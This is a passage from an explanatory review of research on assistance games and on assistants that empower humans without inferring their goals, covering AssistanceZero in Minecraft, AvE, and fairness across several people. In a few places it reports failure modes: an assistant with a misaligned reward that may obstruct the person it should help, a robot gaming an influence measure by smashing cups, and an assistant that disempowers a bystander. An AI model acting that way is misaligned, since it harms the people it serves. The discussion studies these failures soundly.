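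*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to assistants that can ask their users questions in conversation, but it uses a language model to model the user. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study games in which the person deliberately acts to reveal their goal and the robot expects this. In some of these games, one action is enough to identify the goal, even when a robot that assumed the person was just doing the task could not tell the possible goals apart. An owner might communicate this way without words by lifting the letter with exaggerated care before leaving the room, as long as the robot knew the care was meant for it.

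### Building a house without seeing the blueprint

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues used the block-building video game Minecraft to create an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees a translucent blueprint of a house and starts to build it, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. The pair gains a point for every block either of them correctly places or removes, and loses one for every mistake.

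A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its network predicts the blueprint and the person's next move from what has happened so far, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

The assistant also needed a simulated person to practice with. Simulated people who only maximized the reward finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. Assistants trained with these overly rational partners were the least helpful. Training worked better with a partner that combined planning with imitation of five real players and finished 44% of a house in the same time.

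The table compares assistants in 1,000 simulated games. The first imitation baseline predicts the builder's next action and takes that action when its confidence is high. The second was also trained on recordings of an expert helping.

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | None |
| Imitates builders | 240 | 2.3% |
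| Imitates builders, then an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people built houses with different assistants and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5. On average, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the assistant trained to imitate an expert 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. Participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

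This is the best evidence so far that a machine can work out a complicated goal from behavior and then act on it without conversation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, since the expert appeared in only nine recorded sessions. The assistant also received the exact position of every block instead of video, and it had practiced on goals from a collection of houses designed by people. The reward depends only on whether blocks match the blueprint, so nothing in the game corresponds to a letter that the person forgot to mention.

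In one failed attempt to help the standard method learn, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, so it no longer shared the person's objective. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by keeping the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a simpler version in which a person and an assistant interact repeatedly, so computation is becoming less of an obstacle. The programmer still has to supply the right possible goals.

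### Helping without working out the goal

A robot might avoid that problem if it could help without knowing the goal. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose that it increase the person's ability to control the environment. They estimate this ability from how widely the outcomes of random actions vary, and they tested the approach with people steering a simulated vehicle or device by remote control.

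*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures how much a person's present action reveals about the future state, based on the person's actual behavior. This quantity is the mutual information I(a_H; s⁺|s). Suppose the owner turns left toward the kitchen half the time and right toward the study the other half. If both doors are open, the turn determines the room, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a box blocks the study and the owner always ends up in the kitchen, it is 0. A robot that maximizes this quantity will move the box without knowing what the owner wants in the study. In tests on a grid with obstacles and in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the method outperformed earlier methods of its kind.

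This approach can penalize the robot for sweeping the table even if no programmer thought of letters, because sweeping leaves the owner unable to drink from the cups or finish the letter. But the measure depends on what the owner currently does, so losing a letter the owner hasn't touched for a week may barely affect it.

People can also influence outcomes they don't care about. Whenever its owner glances left or right, a robot could throw a cup in that direction. The owner's glances would then determine where the pieces land, which would give the owner at most 1 bit of influence per throw and ruin a cup each time. This is literal fulfillment again, with "give people more control" as the goal.

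*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, under certain conditions, greater influence guarantees the person a certain level of reward on average. One condition is that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, so that the person is as likely to want a soaked letter as a dry one. Real people's wants are not spread evenly, and a robot that knew even a little about them could do much better.

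*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the same idea more modestly. Its assistant learns to complete only the predictable part of what a programmer is typing and leaves the rest, which involves decisions, to the programmer. A household robot could likewise carry cups to the sink, where they go every evening, but leave a letter for someone in the house to deal with. It would need to recognize which parts of a task are routine, which it could learn from video.

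*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant devoted to a single user can leave a bystander with less control, as when a robot clears a desk for one member of a household by moving another's papers. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines many people's power fairly, both across people and over time. This objective requires a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and what they expect of one another, but not beliefs about what each person is trying to do. A robot without language would have to learn that model by watching people.
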